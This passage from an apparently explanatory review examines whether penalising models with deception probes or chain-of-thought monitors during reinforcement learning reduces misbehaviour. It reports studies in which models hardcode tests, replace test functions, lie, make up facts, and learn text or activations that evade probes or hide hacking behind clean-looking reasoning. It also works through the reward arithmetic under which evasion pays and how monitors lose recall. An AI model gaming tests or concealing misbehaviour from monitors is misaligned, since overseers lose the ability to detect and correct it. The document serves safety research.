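Cundy and Gleave expect recall, exploration and the KL penalty to matter on other datasets too, but think the recall at which models turn deceptive will probably change. Both studies trained only on DolusChat, where every comparison is between a truth and a lie. Real reviewers also compare two honest answers of different quality, or two answers that are both slightly misleading. Their mistakes vary with the subject and the wording, whereas the simulated reviewers follow a fixed rule. DolusChat also doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't show whether lying would bring a larger or smaller advantage in ordinary work.

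The results also depend on the starting models. Meta and Alibaba had already trained the Llama and Qwen models to be helpful and honest, and the KL penalty kept the policies close to versions that often told the truth. A model that began with more deception would probably end with more, because the reference model's lying strongly predicted the final result. The penalty would also give less protection in reasoning training, where developers often use much smaller values of β.

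The recall figures were measured on lies that models were asked to tell. Frontier models wrote the deceptive answers in DolusChat on instruction, and when Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted lies in a Llama model's own words, they usually had to tell it to deceive. But some lies came without instruction, including 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers in a test set from the 8-billion-parameter model. A probe that almost perfectly separated instructed lies from the truth flagged only 9% of these uninstructed lies and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Many were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken. Even so, a developer who measured 99% recall on instructed lies could be training with a detector that misses nearly all the lies the model tells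 without being told to.

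## Probes as training signals in coding and factual tasks

In the DolusChat experiments, the researchers supplied the lies, but reward hacking usually starts when a model finds a way to cheat during training and is rewarded for it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues gave models short Python problems and let them see the test case that would decide their score. They didn't tell the models to cheat, but a penalty on long outputs made hardcoding the best-scoring policy. They then penalised responses that a deception probe scored as dishonest, and trained four models with various sizes of this probe penalty and various values of β.

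Higher values of both settings made honest policies substantially more likely. Once both were high enough, training against the probe produced honest models that passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat, and this was true of all four. At lower values, more runs ended in cheating, and some of the cheating models had become obfuscated policies, which write text that the probe scores as honest.

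A high β helps because the starting models were unlikely to produce either hardcoded programs or the unusual text that got those programs past the probe. A larger detector penalty presumably helps by removing the net reward for partly concealed answers.

By the end of training, obfuscated policies often had lower probe scores than honest ones. A developer who trained several models and kept the one with the lowest probe score could easily end up with one that cheats.

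### Why a reward penalty acts on text

Taufeeque and colleagues also prove that ordinary policy-gradient training, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, gives a model no direct push to change its activations against a probe. Suppose the reward for a response y is

R(y) = T(y) − λ · d(y)

where T is the task reward, d the probe's score and λ the size of the penalty. If the probe reads the model in training, a change to the weights can affect the average reward in two ways. It can change which responses the model writes, or it can change the activations that accompany a given response. The full derivative has a term for each:

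∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(y)] − λ · E[∇d(y)]

A policy-gradient algorithm computes only the first term. It treats R as a fixed number for each finished response and adjusts the weights to make that response more or less probable. A weight change that altered the activations but left the probability of every response unchanged would contribute nothing to ∇log π(y), so the algorithm does not push the weights towards it. The model has only one set of activations for a given text at any moment, so training never compares the same text under two sets of activations and rewards the one with the lower score.

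It does compare different texts. An unflagged hack is reinforced as strongly as an honest success, so whatever distinguishes its text becomes more common, as in the example of the 200 hacks.

Adding the probe's score to the loss, by contrast, brings in the second term. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from Zurich and Tübingen, used this method to make models less harmful or more honest, with a KL penalty to preserve their other abilities. With a fixed probe, training moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary but left the unwanted behaviour largely intact. Refitting the probe after each update improved behaviour a good deal. A new probe fitted to the finished model could still detect the trained property about as well as one fitted to the original, so Nanda's worry that refitting would leave nothing for a probe to detect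 was not borne out in these runs.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, refitting the probe made little difference to how often models ended up honest or to the kind of policy they learned. This is roughly what we would expect from the derivation, because refitting helps a probe follow representations that are moving away from it, but under a reward penalty the evasion is mostly in the text.

### Representation drift

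Activations still moved in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in runs with no detector penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect using AUC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike recall, AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

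Before reinforcement learning, general deception probes, fitted to examples from outside the coding task, detected hardcoding with an AUC of about 0.99. Afterwards, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66. At 0.38, an honest program gets a higher deception score than a hardcoded one 62% of the time. But a new probe fitted to labelled examples of hardcoding from the same task reached an AUC of 1.00, so the trained model still represented the difference between hardcoding and an honest solution, though no longer as deception.

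The models' answers to questions fit this reading. They called hardcoding acceptable in 10–40% of responses before training and 45–65% afterwards. Fitting the general deception probes to the trained model's activations didn't make them work either. So the remedy that worked needs labelled examples of the particular hack, which developers have only for hacks already found.

Some drift probably comes from changing a model's weights at all. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models and then fine-tuned the models in routine ways, without penalising them for setting off the probes. In about 43% of the cases that used LoRA, a common low-compute method of fine-tuning, the probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more. Newly fitted probes recovered most of the loss. The effect varied widely with what the probe detected. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of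 all cases for probes that detected personal data, but in only 8% for probes that predicted refusals. The size of the effect may not carry over, because these probes looked for things like harmful requests and personal data, and the training was not reinforcement learning.

### Whether the penalty adds to the drift

Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe penalty didn't increase drift beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning produced. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, got a different result. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems, with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. A program earned a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code, whether or not it passed. They ran every set-up ten times.

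To separate the two kinds of evasion, they ran the same responses through the trained model and the original one and compared the probe's scores. If the text alone explains a low score, the probe scores the response equally low on both models. Across the runs with a probe penalty, the text changed first. Once hacking had become the dominant behaviour, the trained model's activations shifted too, and scores fell by a further 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

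The location of the shift suggests that the penalty caused it. The reward used a probe on layer 22, where the shift was large. The shift was smaller at layer 18, and comparable probes detected none at layer 9 and a slight shift in the opposite direction at two later layers. When Wong and colleagues used the same kind of probe for screening, dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, the activations did not shift against the probe, although models still learned to hack.

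This doesn't refute the proof, which rules out only a direct push. The penalty could still affect activations indirectly. The same weights produce every response, so an update that favours low-scoring responses also strengthens the internal processing behind them, and some of that processing may carry over to other hacks. Nobody has shown that this happened. The two studies also used different tasks, and Wong and colleagues set β to 0.001, which hardly restrains the policy when the reward is 3. The penalty could plausibly affect activations mainly under pressure that strong, but the experiments don't settle this.

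One run raises a different worry, that training can damage the probe even when the model never starts hacking. Wong and colleagues had set the probe's threshold low, and at the start it flagged around 60% of responses, all of them honest. During training, the model's activations drifted until the flags had almost stopped. This made the probe more accurate on the training responses, since every flag had been a false alarm, but its recall on a separate set of real hacks fell from 89% to 48%. The same run can therefore produce both a genuine fix and a damaged detector, and nothing in the model's outputs would have revealed the damage.

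The size of the penalty involved a similar trade-off. Light penalties did not stop hacking, and the models hacked without first learning to evade the probe. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking but were associated with more drift, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). At the heaviest setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score to as much as twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs collapsed. In those runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and returned wrong answers that earned little and were not flagged. Few developers would mistake this for success, but people debating whether to train against detectors seldom consider that a model might neither cheat nor solve the problems honestly.

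### Accuracy as a measure of a weak detector

Optimists like to cite a result from *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers. It used the same coding task, with three runs per set-up. Without a detector, the model started hacking in every run and ended up hacking 79% of the time. A penalty from a probe that was about 80% accurate during training stopped the hacking completely in all three runs. The researchers also tested a 90% accurate detector, which they made by flipping 10% of the true labels at random. It was more accurate than the probe, but the model still started hacking in one of the three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

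Three runs against three, with a difference of one, is slim evidence that the probe was better. But the reason for the one failure is instructive. Penalties were 3, the same as the reward for passing. A flagged hack therefore kept only the 0.5 for valid code, and a missed one earned 3.5, so on average a hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest program that failed earned 0.5. On problems that the model couldn't solve, hacking still earned more on average, and with a penalty of exactly 3 this would have been true at any recall below 100%. Raising the penalty to 4 lowers the average reward for a hack to −0.1. *Steering RL Training* suggests this change but warns that it would also punish honest work more, because the heavier penalty also applies to false alarms.

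*Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have avoided the same failure by flagging precursors of hacking, such as attempts that don't yet work, and so stopping the habit before it could form. The figures are consistent with this. Each run produced 51,200 responses, of which at most three were hacks. With so few hacks, an accuracy of 80% can only mean that the probe wrongly flagged about a fifth of the responses that weren't hacks. It gives almost no information about recall. The 90% detector, by construction, missed one hack in ten. The two accuracies measure different things, so it isn't clear that the probe was worse at catching hacks.

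The follow-up study also supports the idea about precursors. Wong and colleagues used 100% accurate labels to screen out every true hack, but the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it passed the tests without solving the problem. Training therefore still included failed attempts to replace the tests and correct solutions that replaced them needlessly. Both became more common until hacking emerged. A less accurate detector that also flagged these responses would have worked better.

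High accuracy can also go with low recall. These are the figures for the probes in the follow-up, measured before training on responses from the same tasks:

| Task and threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, strict | 0.8% | 13% | 67% |
| Coding, middle | 9.6% | 51% | 76% |
| Coding, loose | 39.7% | 88% | 70% |
| Medical advice, strict | 10.4% | 18% | 62% |
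| Medical advice, loose | 48.1% | 75% | 61% |

In the coding task, penalties at low recall did not reduce hacking, while looser thresholds suppressed it more often. In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a wrong one. The probe at the strict threshold did not reduce this agreement. A version with the loose threshold cut it by 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the partial credit. That version also used screening and easier questions, so the threshold alone may not explain the drop. Its accuracy was one point lower than the strict version's.

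Even recall doesn't measure whether a detector's misses share a pattern. Wong and colleagues repeated the flipped-label comparison over ten runs, this time using two real detectors, a probe fitted to other kinds of dishonesty and a language-model judge. Detectors with random errors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, stopped hacks and preserved coding ability at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. The real detectors' misses followed a pattern that the policy could learn, unlike random misses.

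In the two studies, whether a probe suppressed hacking depended on how closely its training examples matched the misbehaviour that later appeared. The successful probe in *Steering RL Training* learned from labelled hacks in the same task, and a similar probe in the follow-up also suppressed hacking. Most runs with the general deception probe ended in hacking. These results don't support the claim that a weak probe beats a strong detector. Activations still shifted against the matched probe by 0.32 on runs whose hacks it hadn't been fitted to, although hacking stayed rare.

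The earlier study also found signs of evasion. In the runs where the model began hacking, detectors lost about 16 points of accuracy between the start and the end. The researchers looked closely at two of these runs, one with a language-model judge and one with a probe. In both, the style of the responses had changed in ways that correlated with missed hacks. Both were screening runs, and the researchers thought two were too few to support a conclusion.

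In a small student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted a linear probe that identified a small model's correct answers to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly. Performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

### Rewarding corrections in factual writing

The best-known success for probes in training is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). It aimed to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up) in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. Checking such claims normally takes a larger model with web search. The paper estimates that this would have cost about $344,000 for most of one training run, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

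In their system, one probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a fresh prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes, which imitate the larger model's judgements, score the retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for retractions and corrections that score well, if a language-model judge also finds them legible and on topic.

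With this system running, the trained model's hallucinations fell by 58%. Most of that came from the system and not from a change in what the model writes unaided:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

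The figures also depend on the model writing 32 versions of each correction for the probes to choose from. Training contributed to the last two rows by improving the corrections, but the original model already achieved a reduction of around 31% with the same monitoring and its own untrained corrections placed in the answer. The 10% figure is the relevant one for judging whether training against a detector changes behaviour without monitoring.

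The 10% improvement seems to be real. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, another language model showed no preference between answers from before and after training. However, the same larger model supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results. If it tends to miss some kind of false claim, the probes probably learned to miss it too, and the evaluation would not catch it. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to guard against this.

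Two features of the design make concealment less likely. First, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, which makes the term ∇d zero. The text can still change, though, and using a frozen copy didn't stop Cundy and Gleave's models from learning lies that their probe missed. The second feature, which may be the more important difference, is that the probes that detect false claims were never in the reward. Training rewarded good corrections and didn't punish a claim for being flagged, so the model had little to gain by making false claims harder to flag.

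The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the probes selected equally successful corrections. This check used a single training run and tested how well the probes ranked corrections, not whether they could detect false claims. The detection probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 85% of their flags were correct. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but accept that more optimisation might change this.

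### How easy was honesty?

That explanation fits the other results fairly well. A model that doubts a claim can always retract it without learning anything new. Honesty was a little harder in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The models could learn to solve the short problems, but a solution took more text than a hardcoded answer and so earned slightly less reward. The outcome in that study depended on the penalties.

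The programming problems in Wong, Engels and Nanda's two studies were harder still, since the model solved only about 20% of them at the start. With a detector that makes random errors 10% of the time, an honest attempt at that success rate earns an average of 0.5 for valid code plus 0.6 for passing, minus 0.3 for false alarms. The total is 0.8, the same as for a hack. By the time hacking usually broke out, the model solved about 35% of the problems, and an honest attempt earned 1.25 on average. On problems the model could never solve, however, an honest attempt earned only 0.2.

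In an extreme setup, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the behaviour that a probe flagged, so no honest policy could score well. The models learned to evade the probe.

In a second factual task, penalties from a probe did little to stop a model from inventing facts, so the subject matter doesn't explain the difference in results. Wong and colleagues had their model write short biographies, with a reward that gave double weight to the number of factual claims, up to 15. A model that doesn't know 15 facts about somebody can only reach that number by inventing some. Without a detector, the model came close to the maximum, while the share of its claims that an encyclopaedia article supported fell from 23% to 11%. A hallucination probe used as a penalty did nothing to prevent this, and an improved version reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The improved probe caught 68% of such biographies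 before training, but about 30% of those that emerged during training. Admitting doubt would have earned the model almost nothing in this task, whereas Gemma could earn its reward that way in the Goodfire study.

These comparisons across studies are loose because the models, the probes and the strength of the KL penalty varied along with the difficulty of honest work. Wong and colleagues also varied difficulty alone, by training the coding model on sets of problems of which it could initially solve 20%, 38% or 49%. With no detector, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking began about 70 steps later. It also hacked less on easier problems when trained with a probe or a judge. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set barely changed the rate of hacking, which suggests that easier problems do more than delay it.

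## Penalties on written reasoning

A reward penalty gives a model no direct push to change its activations, but it pushes directly on written reasoning, because the model writes its chain of thought in the same way as its answer. If c is the reasoning and o is the output that follows it, policy-gradient training computes

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(c)] + E[R · ∇log π(o | c)]

The first term makes reasoning more probable if the responses that contain it have a higher R than average. A monitor that reads the reasoning can lower R, so the model learns to write reasoning that the monitor does not penalise. The term remains when R depends only on the output, so training can change the reasoning even if no grader reads it.

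### OpenAI's experiment

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known test of such a penalty, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on realistic coding tasks, where it often hacked the tests, for example by returning the exact values the tests checked for. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught these hacks far more accurately than one that saw only the model's actions. Baker and colleagues then reduced the model's reward when the chain-of-thought monitor found an intent to cheat in its reasoning.

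The result depended on how long training continued. Baker and colleagues, quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, report a "strict improvement" at relatively low levels of optimisation, where the model became more capable and hacked no more than one trained without the penalty. With further training, it kept hacking but wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

Baker and colleagues describe the early gain in capability as small, and the rate of hacking stayed the same. This is a weaker result than a switch from hacking to honest work. "Relatively low" is also hard to apply elsewhere, since an amount of training that is low for one model and reward may be high for another.

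They also built a toy task with a simple hack that was easy to verify, so they could count hacks whether or not the monitor flagged them. Without the penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on. With the penalty, it cheated less but still fairly often, and its hacks did not trigger the monitor. In terms of M = F + U, the penalty lowered total misbehaviour M and removed most of the flagged part F, but left a large unflagged part U. The penalty therefore both reduced cheating and hid some of it. In both runs, the share of tasks the model solved without cheating eventually fell.

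Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that training against a static monitor will probably produce a model that hides its reward hacking. The experiment supports this for a monitor that reads only the reasoning, but that restriction may have affected the result.

### What the monitor did not read

The monitor used to penalise the model's reasoning could not see its tool calls or code edits. Baker and colleagues left these out to study pressure on the reasoning by itself, and they accept that a developer would more naturally show the monitor everything. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts Josh Levy's objection that this omission made concealment the easiest option for the model.

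The reward has the same form as with a probe penalty, except that the detector scores only the reasoning:

R = T(o) − λ · d(c)

A hack therefore avoids the penalty completely if the written reasoning doesn't reveal it. In the coding example, such a hack would earn the full reward of 1, twice the average for an honest attempt. The penalty makes honest work score better than cheating only when the reasoning reveals the cheating. Cheating in the toy task probably fell only because some hacks were harder to carry out, or less likely to occur to the model, when it didn't write about them.

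If the monitor also read the actions, it would need to catch just over a quarter of the quiet hacks for honest work to earn more. So Levy is right that the experiment made honest behaviour unusually unlikely. Anthropic's backdoor experiment is consistent with this, since two monitors used together were harder to evade than either alone.

How much it would help to let the monitor read everything depends on the hack. Once the reasoning looks clean, the monitor has to recognise the hack from the actions, which Baker and colleagues had found monitors do much less accurately. The toy hack was easy to recognise, so Levy's change would probably have worked there. For a subtle flaw in a large program, the monitor might not reach even 25% recall, especially after the model had learned which flaws the monitor misses. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector scored the deceptive answers themselves, but below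 a certain recall their models still learned lies that it missed. Levy's objection therefore weakens the claim that penalties on reasoning always end in concealment, but it doesn't show that a monitor with full access would be safe to train against.

### Sorting the rewards before training

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, try to predict when training will make reasoning less informative. They split the reward into two terms, one for the output and one for the reasoning:

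R = R_output(o) + R_reasoning(c)

Before training, the researchers classify the output term and the reasoning term as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They predict that aligned terms will make the model easier to monitor, orthogonal terms will make no difference, and conflicting terms will make monitoring harder. To test this, they classified a set of training environments, trained language models in them, and measured how well a monitor could still use the models' reasoning to oversee them.

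The coding example can illustrate all three classes. If the visible tests reward hardcoded answers and the developer penalises any reasoning that mentions hardcoding, the terms conflict, because the output term rewards a plan that the reasoning term penalises the model for writing down. A small reward for writing in plain English would be roughly orthogonal, since a model can plan either an honest solution or a hack in plain English. A reward for working through the steps that a correct program needs would be aligned if only correct programs pass the tests.

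Training with conflicting terms reduced monitorability in these experiments, but Kaufmann and colleagues also found that such terms were difficult to optimise. This fits the optimists' view that concealment is hard when a hack needs a written plan, and it may help explain why Baker and colleagues saw some benefit before concealment appeared. Hardcoding, which takes little planning, would avoid most of this difficulty.

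*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* uses the framework to separate kinds of training that people often group together. It suggests that rewarding legible reasoning is probably orthogonal to most output rewards, whereas penalising thoughts about reward hacking conflicts with them. It also predicts little harm from the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from reasoning and answers that a copy of itself wrote when told to consult safety rules. The reasoning and the answers both follow the rules, so the training signals for the two mostly agree.

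To use the framework, a developer must know which behaviour the output reward reinforces. For example, a penalty on mentioning hardcoding conflicts with the output reward if a hardcoded program can pass the tests, but not if the tests are hidden and the program would fail them. A developer who has missed a loophole may classify a conflicting penalty as harmless, while one who has found every loophole can classify the terms correctly but has less need of the monitor. The framework is most useful for ruling out combinations that are already visibly bad, such as penalising a model for writing about behaviour that its reward is known to reinforce.

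### When nobody penalises the reasoning

After their experiment, Baker and colleagues recommended training only against monitors that read the output, not the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, shows two ways this training can still produce obfuscated reasoning.

The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and start to write safe-looking reasoning too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this parametric spillover, a term it takes from Marks and colleagues. For example, if a developer penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its output, the model may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning while continuing to cheat.

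In the other mechanism, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely. When the output earns reward, training also reinforces the reasoning, through the term E[R · ∇log π(c)].

Suppose that a model's hacks all pass the tests and earn 1, and that the model loses 2 if its final message to the user admits the hack. Half of the hacks follow reasoning that discusses the hack openly, and 60% of these end in an admission. The other half follow silent reasoning, and only 10% of these end in an admission. The average rewards are

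open reasoning: 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2

silent reasoning: 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8

Although the monitor doesn't read it, silent reasoning earns a reward that is 1 higher on average than written reasoning. Under the formula for the best policy with β = 1, the share of hacks that use silent reasoning rises from 50% to about 65%.

Lowering β further would raise that share only to about 69%, because the model can also avoid the penalty by reasoning openly and then leaving the admission out of the final message. The effect would be much larger if open reasoning always led to an admission, since the model could then avoid the penalty only by changing its reasoning. The effect is therefore strongest when the output follows closely from the written reasoning, which is also when that reasoning is most useful to a monitor.

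*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also introduces a mitigation for each mechanism. The mitigations improved the trade-off between task performance and monitorability compared with ordinary training, so developers can probably avoid some of the damage. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, it is unclear whether spillover could go further and lead models to reason in a code that people can't read.

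A monitor can fail even when training doesn't penalise the model for looking unsafe. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with a correct reward. A language-model monitor then read the prompt, the task's stated aim and the model's reasoning, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different aim.

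These are the results, averaged over the three models:

| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Hack rate with correct reward | Hack rate with flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering within a word limit | Answers over the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Comparing two equally good answers | The answer from a Gemini model | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | Programs that pass some tests and fail others | 14% | 62% | 0.17 |

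The score is the share of responses the monitor flags from models with the flawed reward, multiplied by the share it leaves unflagged from models with the correct reward. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged responses by tossing a coin would score 0.25. The scores are low mainly because the monitor missed most hacks, flagging only 18% on average. The coding scores also varied a lot between repeated runs.

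In the word-limit task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times as much as it allowed. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models tend to reason about the prompt, while training teaches them to produce whatever earns reward. The models could write too much without planning to, so they had no need to mention it in their reasoning.

These hacks were simpler than most that worry developers. The monitor did not see the outputs, where a program that counts words would have caught every overlong answer. The experiment still weakens the case for treating clean reasoning as evidence of honest behaviour, because the reasoning looked clean without any pressure from a monitor.

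Yan and Hewitt propose telling the model what seems to earn a high reward. They collect responses with a range of rewards, ask a language model to guess what earns a high score, and keep the guess that most helps an untrained model to earn reward. They add this description to the prompts during training. On average, this raised one measure of monitorability by 42 percentage points and another by 24, and a coding model began to write statements like "We need to produce buggy solution". The developer doesn't need to know about the hack in advance, but still has to repair the reward, because the method makes cheating easier to see without removing it.

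### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Developers have mostly agreed not to train on reasoning. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, companies avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It also says that supervising reasoning might turn out to be worth the loss of monitorability. Korbak, Carroll and Baker have restated OpenAI's commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless exposed reasoning to graders by mistake.

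Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some of them, the code included preference models, which score how good a response seems, so the reasoning could have affected their scores. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

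Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have made avoiding such training a clear priority. Anthropic later said that work on its pilot risk report had supported changes to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Opus 4.6 then had a separate, much smaller error near the end of its training. According to the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and planned controls to bring this below 0.1%.

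| Models | Share of training exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories |

These percentages measure how often a grader had access to the reasoning, not how strongly the reasoning affected the reward. A program that received the whole transcript but ran only the finished code would put no pressure on the reasoning. A preference model that marked down worrying thoughts might put a lot of pressure on it, even if it graded only a small share of episodes.

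After training Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how well the model could pursue a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On one test, SHADE-Arena, it succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a second test, it did slightly better or slightly worse than an earlier Claude Opus model, depending on the setting. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Its performance didn't suffer, so it doesn't seem to have hidden useful information in the exact wording. Anthropic thinks it's plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but doesn't know by how much.

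None of these tests isolates the effect of the exposure. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, which alone could explain the higher success rate. Opus 4.6 is a poor comparison in any case, because the same error affected it. A clean test would need a second copy of Mythos Preview trained without the error. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. That shows the written reasoning omits important things, but models can omit them for many reasons other than a penalty.

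Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, mainly criticised Anthropic's procedures. It estimated that noticing the error in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It suggested inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning they shouldn't, the chance that all 100 look fine is about 0.02%. This inspection would almost certainly miss an error that affects one input in 10,000, so Redwood also proposed an automatic test that alters only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

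Redwood worries most about such mistakes with more dangerous models, whose developers may rely on evaluations that training has made unreliable without their noticing. It acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, and thinks the company is more careful with measures that matter more to that case.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He puts more weight on spillover, because Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the output, where graders score it. He also expects training against the reasoning to affect mostly what a model writes when it doesn't need to write its reasoning out. If he is right, such training would do less to help a model carry out a complicated plan without writing it out, so monitors would remain more useful for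 catching misbehaviour that takes long reasoning.

### OpenAI's disclosure, and how small pressure adds up

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders (language models whose scores helped to set the reward) could see the reasoning. It searched its past training runs and found that some graders had read it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts).

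OpenAI invited Redwood Research to review its investigation into accidentally grading models' reasoning during training. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives OpenAI's two main reasons to think the damage was small. Giving a grader access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the error had not changed this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

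The review's author considered this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, and said it removed about 80% of the concern the news had raised. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or specific for these checks to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million trajectories overall, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing the grader's average scores or the general measure of monitorability.

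Frontier training runs are so large that such effects are hard to rule out. The review assumes that pressure adds up in proportion to its strength, so 10,000 trajectories in which the reasoning has a ten-thousandth of its possible influence on the reward would change the reasoning about as much as one trajectory with full influence. A training run might involve ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the grader had access to the reasoning in 1.5% of the run, and that access mattered in 1% of the affected trajectories, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have carried that pressure. Redwood Research thinks this could still be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability.

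OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately rewarded particular properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, and found that various amounts of training did not change those properties. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidents had in any released model. This is the best evidence from either company that limited exposure can be harmless, but a model may learn to leave out a rare admission much faster than it learns a general change of tone. The review recommends that OpenAI repeat the experiments with properties closer to the ones that matter, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a misaligned aim.

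Even a clear result from these investigations would answer only part of the question about training against detectors, because they measured whether the models' reasoning had become less revealing, not whether the models misbehaved less. According to the review, there is about a 3% chance that the exposure led the affected models to stop mentioning misaligned aims or other worrying things. In that case, the review adds, monitors would probably still catch most damaging actions, because the reasoning needed to carry them out would remain visible.

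## Early pressure, and models that conceal on purpose

The argument that honesty is the easier way to pass a detector assumes a model that isn't yet trying to hide anything. If that is true only early in training, developers would do best to use their detectors then. Neel Nanda recorded this idea in 2022 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of 19 reasons to study model internals. Supporters of the idea granted that a sophisticated deceiver could defeat an interpretability tool used in training, but thought a crude one could not. They also thought that training produces sophisticated deceivers only by way of crude ones, so penalising crude deception would steer training away from deceptive models altogether.

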